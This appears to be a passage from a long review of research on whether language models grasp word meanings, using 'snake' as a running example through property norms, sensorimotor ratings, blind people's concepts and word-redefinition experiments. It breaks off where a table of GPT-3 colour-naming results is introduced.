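In a property-listing task, participants get a word and write down what is true of the thing it names. For "snake", someone might write "has no legs", "hisses", "is long" and "can be venomous". Researchers then count how many participants listed each property. Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known English collection of this kind in 2005, and researchers in Cambridge added a larger one, the CSLB norms, in 2014. These collections record what comes to mind, which is much less than what people know. Hardly anyone would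 write that a snake has a liver, though most people would say it does if asked.

Word-association norms come from a looser task, in which participants write the first words they think of, which need not be true of the thing named. In Britain, "snake" may well bring "ladder" to mind because of the board game Snakes and Ladders. The LLM World of Words, published in 2025, contains three language models' answers to more than 12,000 cue words from a human study of this kind. Agreement with people on associations is weaker evidence of knowledge than agreement on properties, since someone could learn to answer "ladder" without learning anything about snakes.

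A program that only tracks which words go together can also get properties wrong. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reproduces a group of food words that researchers obtained in 1998 by analysing the neighbours of words in speech to small children. The group includes "playdough", because small children eat it and parents talk about it much as they talk about food. The program picked up a real pattern in parents' speech, but the pattern doesn't separate food from other things children put in their mouths.

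Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave the property-listing task to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, and did this ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four categories: sensations and actions, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. The three leading models gave many more verbal associations and far fewer feelings than people do.

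For each noun, the researchers compared how the properties given by a model and by people were spread over the categories. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the best model reached 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 other abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

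The gap was smaller when models and people rated 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or emotion. The best model scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. So the models had much of the information but did not produce it when listing properties freely. This may be because developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and a request for properties may elicit something like a dictionary entry. "Snake" is also an easier case for models than "justice", because more of what people list about snakes is plain fact.

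Models' answers also depend on the task when the words are concrete. In 2023, Siddharth Suresh and colleagues tested how people and models judge similarity among reptiles, amphibians and tools. Within each task, the models' answers matched people's fairly well. But the same model's answers changed more from one task to another than people's did, so how similar a model judged a snake and a lizard to be could depend on how the question was asked.

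### Ratings of what people see, hear and do

Lists leave out whatever participants don't think to mention, whereas ratings cover the same questions for every word. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven dimensions not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

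Because people's ratings differ, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's about as well as another person's did. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse. The snake questions are illustrations.

| Kind of rating | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sense nor movement | Is a snake exciting or calming? | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
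| Senses | How much do you experience a snake by hearing? | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do you experience a snake with your hands and arms? | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The models only had to predict people's ratings, which they could do without hearing or touching anything. The instructions for rating excitement, for instance, asked how exciting human beings think each word is. On the senses and movement, three of the four models still did this less well than a person. The models did worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is either because people write less about it or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

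GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that people's ratings link to sight, and this link accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement, compared with 26% for the two Google models. This fits the idea that images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and no one outside the companies could vary the images alone. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that larger models came closer to people, though none came as close as people are to each other. In that study, GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o.

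In a follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's ratings, so training on images evidently does not guarantee good ratings. They then trained the model further on human ratings and tested it on English words. They compared which words counted as similar for the model and for people, across all the senses and movements.

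| Version of the model | Match with people |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.192 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.577 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.724 |

Training on people's ratings gave the model no sensory experience, yet its own ratings improved greatly, and the improvement carried over from Dutch to English. Part of the original gap must therefore have come from how the model used what it had learned, or from misinterpreting the scale's purpose. However, the skill was narrow, since training on the same kind of knowledge in the form of questions and answers barely improved the ratings. This limitation would be odd in a person who had learned that people experience snakes mostly by sight.

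Ratings of single words also miss differences between a word's senses. "Snake" in "snake the drain" involves the hands far more than the animal usually does. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* therefore collects human ratings for ambiguous words in context. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise a deeper question about the comparison: how much sensory experience does language already contain? They mention words whose sound suggests their meaning. "Hiss" is such a word, because saying it makes a noise rather like a snake's, but a text-only model receives only its token.

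### What writers leave out

If people rarely write about how they move around a snake, a model has little text to learn this from. This is an example of reporting bias, people's tendency to mention what is notable and leave out what readers take for granted.

Colour shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 80 of the 100 snakes in a valley are brown and 20 are green, and that hikers write one post about each snake. They mention the colour of every second green snake, because it surprises them, but of only one brown snake in twenty. Their posts then contain "green snake" 10 times and "brown snake" 4 times. A program that took these counts at face value would conclude that 71% of the valley's snakes are green, when the true figure is 20%. (All the numbers are invented.)

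Cory Paik and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 by comparing people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects with the colours mentioned in text and with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the text than to people's judgements, though models also trained on images matched people better. Those models were small by today's standards. A current model can also use sentences that correct the bias, such as a field guide's remark that most snakes in a region are brown, so its answers need not follow how often each colour is mentioned. But someone must have written such a remark, which is less likely for a small area like a valley than for a continent.

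### How much of the senses text contains

Other experiments show that text carries more sensory information than one might expect. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli. The models were given written descriptions, such as the code web designers use for a colour, and three human ratings to illustrate the scale. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

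The models' agreement with people was highest for pitch, at 0.92 for GPT-4, and nearly as high for loudness and colour. It was 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of musical instruments. The figure for consonants was higher than the agreement between two halves of the human participants, which was only 0.46. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' answers, and found that the models rated tones exactly an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

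The three best results concern qualities with a numerical scale. A model could work out from the numbers that one frequency is double another, and it could have learned from books on music that such tones sound alike. This is real knowledge about hearing, but a deaf physicist could have it too. Neither the sound of an oboe nor a snake's hiss has such a simple scale.

GPT-4 improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, which is evidence against the view that images caused the improvement. It also named colours differently in Russian and English, as people do. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both, though it put the boundary between them in a different place than Russian speakers do. In English it called 46 of the 330 colour samples turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

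Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, looked at internal activity instead of answers. They gave Qwen3 models, which had trained only on text, the captions of 1,024 pictures and asked them to imagine seeing what each caption describes. The models wrote 128 tokens in response, and the researchers averaged their internal activity over that text. Meanwhile a separate program trained only on images processed the pictures themselves. For each caption, the researchers found the ten captions nearest to it in the language model and the ten pictures nearest to its picture in the image program, and counted how many matched:

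alignment = average over all captions of (shared neighbours / 10)

The instruction to see raised this score and lowered the corresponding score for a program trained on sounds. An instruction to hear had the opposite effect. Without an instruction, the largest model continued the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" with general remarks about the dish's origins, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka. When instructed to see, the model described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other dishes.

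Two controls showed that the sensory words helped and that they had to suit the scene. Removing them from the model's text lowered the score, and so did adding ten random visual words to each caption. The practical benefit was small. When a Qwen3 model answered questions about pictures using captions from another program, telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%.

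"Perceive" in the paper's title is too strong. The instruction had no such effect on the model's activity while it was only processing the caption. The effect appeared when the model wrote text, so the experiment shows that the model can describe a scene aptly and that apt descriptions of similar things resemble each other. A novelist who has never been to the tropics can do the same for a python in a mangrove swamp. Still, the result counts against the idea that the links around a word like "python" are a random collection, because they fit together well enough to bring similar-looking things closer.

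### Models that take images

Training on pictures reduces reporting bias, because a photograph of a snake shows its colour whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning. (It doesn't remove the bias. People take more photographs of bright green snakes than of dull brown ones.)

Sight is nevertheless the weak point of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the models had to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but 73% of the wrong answers across the test concerned visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

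These figures do not show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by first establishing, independently of how models do, that people can answer its 2,876 visual questions. It excludes questions that can be answered from text or background knowledge alone, and it also finds consistent weaknesses in models.

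A model that recognizes a snake in a picture may still misjudge where it is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the errors that recent models made on 387 visual tasks, first when they answered directly and then when they worked as agents, taking many steps over each task. Mistaken identifications of an object, person or role fell from 181 to 147, but cases in which a model assumed that things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101. If a photograph shows a snake on a wall some way behind a child, a model with this weakness might warn that the snake is on the child's shoulder.

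Such a model would have misread the scene, but its mistake would still have been about a snake. A herpetologist without glasses might make the same mistake and would still know what the word means. Poor sight is therefore weak evidence about understanding, as good sight would be. The results do show that models still link photographs to words less reliably than they link words to each other, which is roughly the reverse of a toddler's situation.

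### People who have never seen a snake

Comparing people blind from birth with sighted people can help show what language conveys without sight. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed to a considerable extent about everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

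The result for colour is surprising because sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering remarks such as "flamingos are pink", they should know colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and where it lives. Someone who knows that a python is a snake can infer that it is long, legless and scaly. Colour is much harder to infer, since closely related snakes can be green, brown or banded.

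Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that blind people might also learn what animals look like from patterns in the language around them, without anyone stating it and without inferring it from the kind of animal. As evidence, they noted that word vectors, which are built only from the contexts in which words appear, predict to some extent people's judgements of how similar animals look. Kim and colleagues answered that inference is still key for both people and models based on word patterns.

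The two accounts are hard to separate, because animals of the same kind tend to appear in similar contexts. "Python" and "boa" appear near similar words partly because both are big snakes, which is also why the animals look alike. Neither study tested the accounts separately by using an animal whose kind and contexts suggest different answers. The slow worm, for example, appears in guides beside snakes, but as a lizard it has eyelids and can blink. A learner that relied only on the words around "slow worm" should say that it cannot blink, while one that reasoned from the kind of animal it is should say that it can.

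*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites reports that blind people's knowledge of concepts strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things most people learn about by sight. But the two groups differ most on animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual properties for animals than sighted participants did. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups' similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places, although blind participants' brains still showed a clear specialisation for living things.

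Some of that difference may come from living in cities as much as from being able to see. The same paper notes that sighted people in industrialised societies compare animals mainly by appearance, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. By the experts' standard, a blind herpetologist could have a better concept of a snake than a sighted office worker who knows snakes from cartoons.

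Most blind participants in an earlier study, which the paper on haptic compensation also describes, could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that size and shape differ from colour because people can learn them by touch as well as by sight. People can perceive a snake's colour only by sight. Someone who has never seen green can know that tree pythons are green, that this hides them among leaves, and that a brown one would be easier to spot there. But they cannot pick out the green snake, and knowing its colour may have little effect on how they otherwise think about snakes.

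A text-only model can give all the same answers about green as a blind person. "Green" plainly means something when a blind person says it, which is a good reason not to treat lack of sight as proof that a word is meaningless. But blind people have their other senses, so their case cannot show what is left of a concept without any senses.

### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

Lists and ratings represent a concept as a set of properties. People also believe that some properties matter more because they cause the others. The psychologist Frank Keil described a raccoon surgically altered to look and act like a skunk. People judge that it is still a raccoon, although a count of its visible properties would classify it as a skunk.

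The same test for snakes might start with painting an adder's zigzag on a grass snake. The snake would then closely match a list of an adder's visible properties. But anyone who thinks that a hidden nature makes a snake what it is will still say that this snake's bite is harmless and that its young will hatch without a zigzag.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024) begins with the example of a raccoon, but its tests use mops, pencils and whistles, for which a 2004 study had already collected people's judgements. In one story, Jane wants to wipe up a water spill, so she ties a bundle of thick cloth to a long stick. Later John finds the object and presses it against another spill. Other versions change one thing: why the object was made, what it is made of, what John wants, or what he does with it. The participant then judges whether the object is a mop,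 whether the story shows what a mop is for, and whether the water got wiped up.

The test is based on a theory that these factors form a chain. Jane's purpose matters because it led her to choose cloth, and John's goal because it leads him to press the cloth down. Once people know what the object is made of and what John does, the purpose and the goal should make little further difference. Replacing the cloth with plastic bags should therefore lower the ratings much more than changing Jane's reason for making the object. People's answers about the mop's function and the water largely follow this pattern.

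GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with people's when it could only say yes or no, and 0.92 on the seven-point scale that the people had used. It also reproduced a pattern in people's answers that the theory had not predicted: when the question was whether to call the object a mop, its material mattered most. GPT-3 used the word "mop" competently, but on the seven-point scale it put the factors in the right order in only three of six comparisons, no better than guessing. Falcon-40B, an open model, got the order right every time in the first experiment. In a second experiment, however, changing the purpose and the goal did not clearly lower its ratings, although it had lowered people's.

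The difference between the models is the study's most informative result, because all of them had learned which words go with "mop". Association could explain some of GPT-4's success, since "plastic bags" fits "mop" less well than "thick cloth" does. But GPT-3 presumably had similar associations, so its worse performance would still need explaining. Another possible explanation for GPT-4's success is that it had processed accounts of the 2004 study in training.

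Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 thinks about mops as people do. Psychologists had assumed that such judgements depend on experience of the physical world. If a language model without that experience gives the same answers, it may have a causal model anyway, or the test may never have measured in people what psychologists thought it did. Anyone who accepts the test as evidence about people but not about language models needs to say what else people's understanding involves.

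Mops, like postage stamps, are also an easier case than snakes, because they are defined by their function and people state that function explicitly. The test does not cover a snake's hidden nature, which depends on ancestry and biology. Asking a current model about Keil's raccoon would add little, because the story appears in many textbooks. It would be better to ask about painted grass snakes, or about an animal for which the model had to work out both the disguise and its consequences.

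### Defining a concept and applying it

A model might also describe the causes correctly but fail to apply them. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress an empress. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise or produce examples. The models nearly always defined the concepts correctly but often failed to apply them. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme. Similarly, a model might explain that venomous animals, such as some snakes, inject their poison, and then list a poisonous toad as venomous.

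The argument is that an exam can measure a student's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain the ABAB rhyme scheme can normally complete a rhyme that follows it. If models fail in ways that no person would, passing the exam does not show that they understand.

One objection is that students also recite definitions they cannot use. Mancoridis and colleagues can accept this, since a good exam includes questions that catch such students. A more serious objection is that a model may fail to apply a concept because of a separate weakness, which may be what happened in the rhyming case. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, gave text-only models tasks that depend on how words look or sound, such as picking out rhyming words. Most of the models scored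 close to the 50% expected from guessing, even after 50 examples. A model may have a coherent concept of a rhyme scheme but a poor idea of which words rhyme, much as a deaf poet might.

Such failures have become rarer as models have improved, but they still occur. Kelly and colleagues wrote their easy questions in groups of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly. The five best models solved every group at least once, but on average they got all variants right on all tries in only 85.8% of groups. So the models could usually answer the questions, but not consistently. BERT had a similar but far worse problem with "a whale" and "whales" in 2020.

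How much models' errors about animals count against understanding depends on what causes them. People make mistakes too, and a tired zookeeper who calls a toad venomous has not lost the concept. But a slip like this is an occasional error by someone who usually gets it right, while an error that recurs whenever the wording changes in a certain way looks more like a sign that the knowledge is tied to the wording. Telling the two apart would require testing whether the errors occur at random or depend on the wording.

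## Experiments that rename words in the prompt

Researchers have run several kinds of renaming tests on trained models, and these differ in how well they separate a word from its concept.

### Text with nonsense in place of words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave chatbots passages in which random, pronounceable strings replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words. The passages kept their word order, small words such as "the" and "with", endings such as "-ed", and any numbers. The chatbots had to turn the passages back into ordinary English. For example, a model restored "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

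On its own, the sentence could just as well be about a man eating a toasted bagel. But the model also had the rest of the paragraph, in which "zawk" occurs twice more, once in "She ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". If this means that she pulled up a zawk and sat down, a zawk is probably a chair, because people pull up few other things before they sit down.

A model might also succeed by recognising a passage it has memorised. Models identified Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" from its first stanza even when nearly every word was replaced by "BLANK". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore used a sports article on the day it appeared, a forum post a few days old, and unpublished writing. In the sports article, a model correctly translated "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards, presumably because those numbers suggest American football. Using new or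 unpublished texts rules out memory of the passage itself, but a model could still rely on memory of many similar passages.

The case is less clear for an older passage about American federal law, which came from the supplementary materials of a 2020 paper. Given the passage with "BLANK" in place of every content word, Gemini 3 Pro recovered the legal principle and named Massachusetts, as the original did. The state that passed a law can't be inferred from grammar, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned about such cases, perhaps from this very text. But it wrote about cigarette packets where the original discussed hearing aids. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw a model recover the hearing aids, and they take this as a sign that models reconstruct the passage instead of retrieving it.

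In the sports article, the model mistakenly turned a player's "seven years of relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth". Both phrases fit the same place in a sentence, as "venomous" and "harmless" do in a guide to snakes. The forum post asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, and OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3's answer became a question about Dutch smoked beef and got almost everything else right.

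These are selected examples. The paper also plots how similar the restored text was to the original for 150 other passages, but leaves the full results for later. It therefore shows that models can restore the text, but not how reliably they do so.

The results count against the simplest version of the association view, since "zawk" had no associations before the prompt. They also give the relational view some support, because word order, small words and a few numbers narrow down the possible meanings enough for a model to often find roughly the right one. But the model may do this by finding the most typical English that fits the pattern, which a sceptic can call association between patterns instead of words. The task is also poorly suited to separating a word from its concept, because the goal is to recover the familiar word. Restoring "snake" in a nonsense passage would not show whether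 the model has the concept of a snake.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce strange language rather than decode it. The prompts described fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in real text, and gave no examples of the output. The researchers collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five models or settings, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama without instruction training. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Success is more informative here because the usual associations often lead away from the right answer. The results refute the claim that models rely only on which tokens occur together and on surface grammar, but they do not address the claim by Bender and colleagues that meaning is something outside the text with which forms are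 paired.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people readily extended a grammatical pattern to an invented verb even when they associated no meaning with the verb. The models' generalisations seemed to depend more on what the verb meant, which goes against the stereotype that models handle only form. The paper adds that success of this kind does not entail that models know what words mean.

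### A familiar word with a new meaning

A prompt can also redefine a familiar word, as in the example of calling a hose a snake. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured how strongly the word's usual meaning interferes with the new one. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete "a word related to 'doctor' is". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital".

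"Forest" and "hospital" might differ in probability for reasons that have nothing to do with doctors. Wang therefore used a neutral control, in which a word with weak associations, such as "class", takes the place of "doctor" both in the definition and in the question. The two possible answers stay the same. Interference is the amount by which "doctor" reduces the model's preference for the right answer:

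interference = [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] with "class" − [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] with "doctor"

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, the first bracket averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and the second was 8.03, so the interference was 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so the odds of "forest" over "hospital" were about 17 million to 1 after a neutral word and about 3,000 to 1 after "doctor". The prior meaning of "doctor" greatly reduced the odds, but "forest" was still far more likely, so a test that only counted right answers would have missed the effect.

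Wang tested 176 words, each in four phrasings, on 11 settings of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Some of the settings were the same model before and after training to follow instructions. Average interference was positive in all 11 settings, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, so the prior meaning typically worsened the odds of the right answer by a factor of 4 to 15. About a fifth of the individual cases showed no interference.

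| Kind of redefinition | Example | Tempting answer | Average interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "tiger" means "pencil" | animal | 3.97 |
| Another sense or a name | "Python" means "programming" | snake | 2.66 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 |

The snake item is a poor test of a new meaning because "Python" was already the name of a programming language. The tiger item is better because "pencil" is not an existing name for a tiger. Except for opposites, interference was greater when the model ordinarily preferred the tempting answer more strongly. After Wang controlled for other differences, interference was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so the leading models may well show less interference.

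People show interference too. In the Stroop task, which dates from 1935, they name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower to say "green" when the word is "red". They are slow because they read "red" so automatically that they cannot ignore it, not because they don't understand "green". Wang borrows the logic of the control from this task but does not suggest that models and people have the same mechanism. The comparison still shows that interference proves little about understanding, since a model should be drawn towards "hospital" whether it understands doctors or only links the two words.

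If a model regularly answered "hospital", that would be better evidence that it follows the word rather than the definition. An answer of "forest" is less informative, because "forest" appears right next to "doctor" in the prompt, so a model could give the right answer by repeating it, without knowing anything about forests. A stricter version would ask for a word that isn't in the prompt and test whether the model is more likely to answer "trees" than "nurse".

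Wang also used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, to look for the source of the interference. The experiment used only opposites, such as "small means big", in five of the smaller models. Wang copied activity from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at the word being defined, the word that defines it, and the later word in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference for the right answer. When the activity for the defining word came from a different item, the recovery was worse in all 142 cases, and on average the preference ended up lower than with no patching.

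Both kinds of patch made the tempting answer less probable, but only the matching one kept the new answer probable. So suppressing the old meaning was not enough, and the model also had to keep the right new meaning attached to the word. However, activity taken from another item usually carried a different answer too, so the experiment cannot show whether the result depended on that attachment or only on which word was stored.

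### When a later sentence undoes the definition

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) used questions whose answers depend on more than the definition. A prompt might say that "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse", and then ask the model to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". To answer "letter", the model has to know what cats chase and then use the new name for it. The study redefined each of 30 words as each of the others, which gave 870 redefinitions, and tested them on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

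On average, the definition raised the probability of the new name from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. The effect was selective, since the definition did not reverse the model's preference when the sentence called for the other word of the pair.

Then the researchers put one more sentence between the definition and the question, without comment. Such a sentence had almost no effect on its own, but after a definition its effect depended on how it related to that definition. The table shows the four cases with invented sentences. In each case, the prompt says "snake" should be interpreted as "hose" and then asks what the gardener attached to the tap.

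| Sentence in between | What it suggests | Effect found for this kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The snake sprayed the roses." | "snake" is the name for a hose | almost none |
| "The hose swallowed a mouse." | "hose" is the name for a snake | reverses the preference, back to "hose" |
| "The hose sprayed the roses." | a hose is still called a hose | reverses the preference, back to "hose" |
| "The snake swallowed a mouse." | a snake is still called a snake | weakens the preference for "snake" without reversing it |

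None of these sentences would affect a model that treated the definition as a fixed rule, and a model that relied on the most recent words would not distinguish between them so clearly. But the second and third sentences both contain "hose", so part of the reversal may come from models' tendency to repeat recent words. Goworek and Dubossarsky say their experiment cannot rule this out.

A reversal is also not always a failure. Someone told to read "snake" as "hose" has not been told to stop saying "hose", so the ordinary word is a good answer in the third case. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that the instruction concerns interpretation, while the test measures which word the model produces. They tried four other wordings on 56 pairs, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This is odd because one of those wordings instructed the model not to change how it produced the words. A model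 that obeyed it would have had no preference for the new name that a later sentence could reverse.

A single careless sentence can change the result of a renaming test. If a researcher who has renamed a hose writes "hose" once by habit, the model may go back to the old word, and the researcher may conclude that it never understood the new one.

### What a blicket inherits from snakes

Made-up words have no prior meaning to compete with the one given in the prompt. If a blicket is a snake, then a blicket has scales, an inference that psychologists call property inheritance. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on this inference with pairs of sentences about animals. In one pair, both sentences say that a "wug" can fly, but the wug is a robin in one and a penguin in the other. The model passes if it assigns "can fly" a higher probability in the robin sentence.

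The properties came from the CSLB norms. Because people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals, the researchers used a version that an earlier team had extended by hand.

In the table, the snake sentences are invented and the accuracies are averages over the 22 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | The same with snakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known animals | "A snake has scales" against "A frog has scales" | 67.1% |
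| One nonce word | "A blicket is a snake. Therefore, a blicket has scales" against the same with "frog" | 68.9% |
| Two nonce words, relevant one last | "A dax is a frog. A blicket is a snake. Therefore, a blicket has scales" against "a dax has scales" | 59.2% |
| Two nonce words, relevant one first | "A blicket is a snake. A dax is a frog. Therefore, a blicket has scales" against "a dax has scales" | 47.2% |

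A link between "snake" and "scales" is enough to pass the second test, so the models' apparent success on it does little to distinguish understanding from association. In the last two tests, "snake" and "frog" are both present whichever answer the model considers, so it has to keep track of which nonce word goes with which animal. Most of these models could not. The larger left-to-right models tended to give the property to whichever creature came last, and one of them, GPT-J, scored 26.2 points below chance.

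Even the correct answers were sometimes suspect. When a model failed to attribute a property to the right known animal, it still got the version with one made-up word right 41.3% of the time. A model that doesn't attribute scales to snakes can hardly have inferred that a blicket has scales because it is a snake.

A follow-up, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024), tested 12 newer models on the hardest items, with instructions and up to six solved examples. With examples, the models did almost as well as they did on known animals. But the right creature in the examples was always the first one mentioned, or always the last, so a model could answer by position alone. When the researchers rephrased the task as a question ("Which one of them has a flat tail?"), several models did this and performed badly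 wherever position led to the wrong answer. The four models trained to follow instructions stayed above chance throughout, although one, a version of OLMo, favoured the first creature whatever the examples showed.

A model might make a correct inference from resemblance rather than category membership. If snakes have some unfamiliar property, an adder probably has it too, and a model could infer this because an adder is a snake or because adders closely resemble other snakes. To separate these explanations, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, invented a property instead of an animal. They asked four models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second item was outside the category, but many of these items resembled its members.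 For example, by a measure based on people's judgements, a bee is more like a bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

For snakes, good test cases would be the thread snake, a snake that looks like an earthworm, and the slow worm, a lizard that looks like a snake. A model that relied on category would extend the property only to the thread snake, while one that relied on resemblance would be more likely to extend it to the slow worm.

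Category largely decided the models' answers, and similarity affected how strongly they gave them. On the measure based on people's judgements, the models answered in line with the category in 79% to 85% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But the probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. This probability was mostly above one half for members of the category, even when the resemblance was low. It was seldom above one half for non-members, except that Llama 3 was often misled by a close resemblance.

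Category and resemblance were also mixed together inside the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that they could change a model's answer by altering part of its internal activity. These changes had the predicted effect in 80% to 85% of cases overall, but in only 63% to 67% of cases where category and resemblance implied different answers.

This does not clearly distinguish models from people. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people, too, are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. Sloman did not test look-alikes from outside the category, so his study doesn't show whether people would be less likely than Llama 3 to extend a property to the bee.

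"Daxable" has no associations, so the model cannot answer by linking it to "adder". But the words "snake" and "adder" are unchanged, and many texts contain the sentence "adders are snakes". The design therefore shows that models use relations between categories, but not whether those relations are between the animals or between their names. The two-creature items from COMPS come closer to separating word from concept, because they attach the category to an invented name and make the wrong answer equally available.

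### Colour names in a rotated space

The experiments so far connect words only to other words. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) connected words to colour codes, which are a little closer to the world, and then deliberately made the connections false. A prompt paired codes with names, such as "(255, 0, 0)" with "red", where the numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue light. The examples included basic colours and shades of red. The model then had to name a colour that had not appeared, such as navy blue.

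A model could have memorised these pairs of names and codes from the web, where tables of colour codes are common. As a control, the researchers treated the three numbers in each code as a position in space and rotated all 367 colours together. This gave every name a wrong code but kept the distances between colours the same. A model that had learned how colours relate could therefore still work out the other names from a few examples, as a walker told that east is called "north" can work out that west is called "south". In a second control, the researchers assigned the names at random, which did not preserve the distances.

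They did the same with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", which they represented by the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for concepts missing from the examples.

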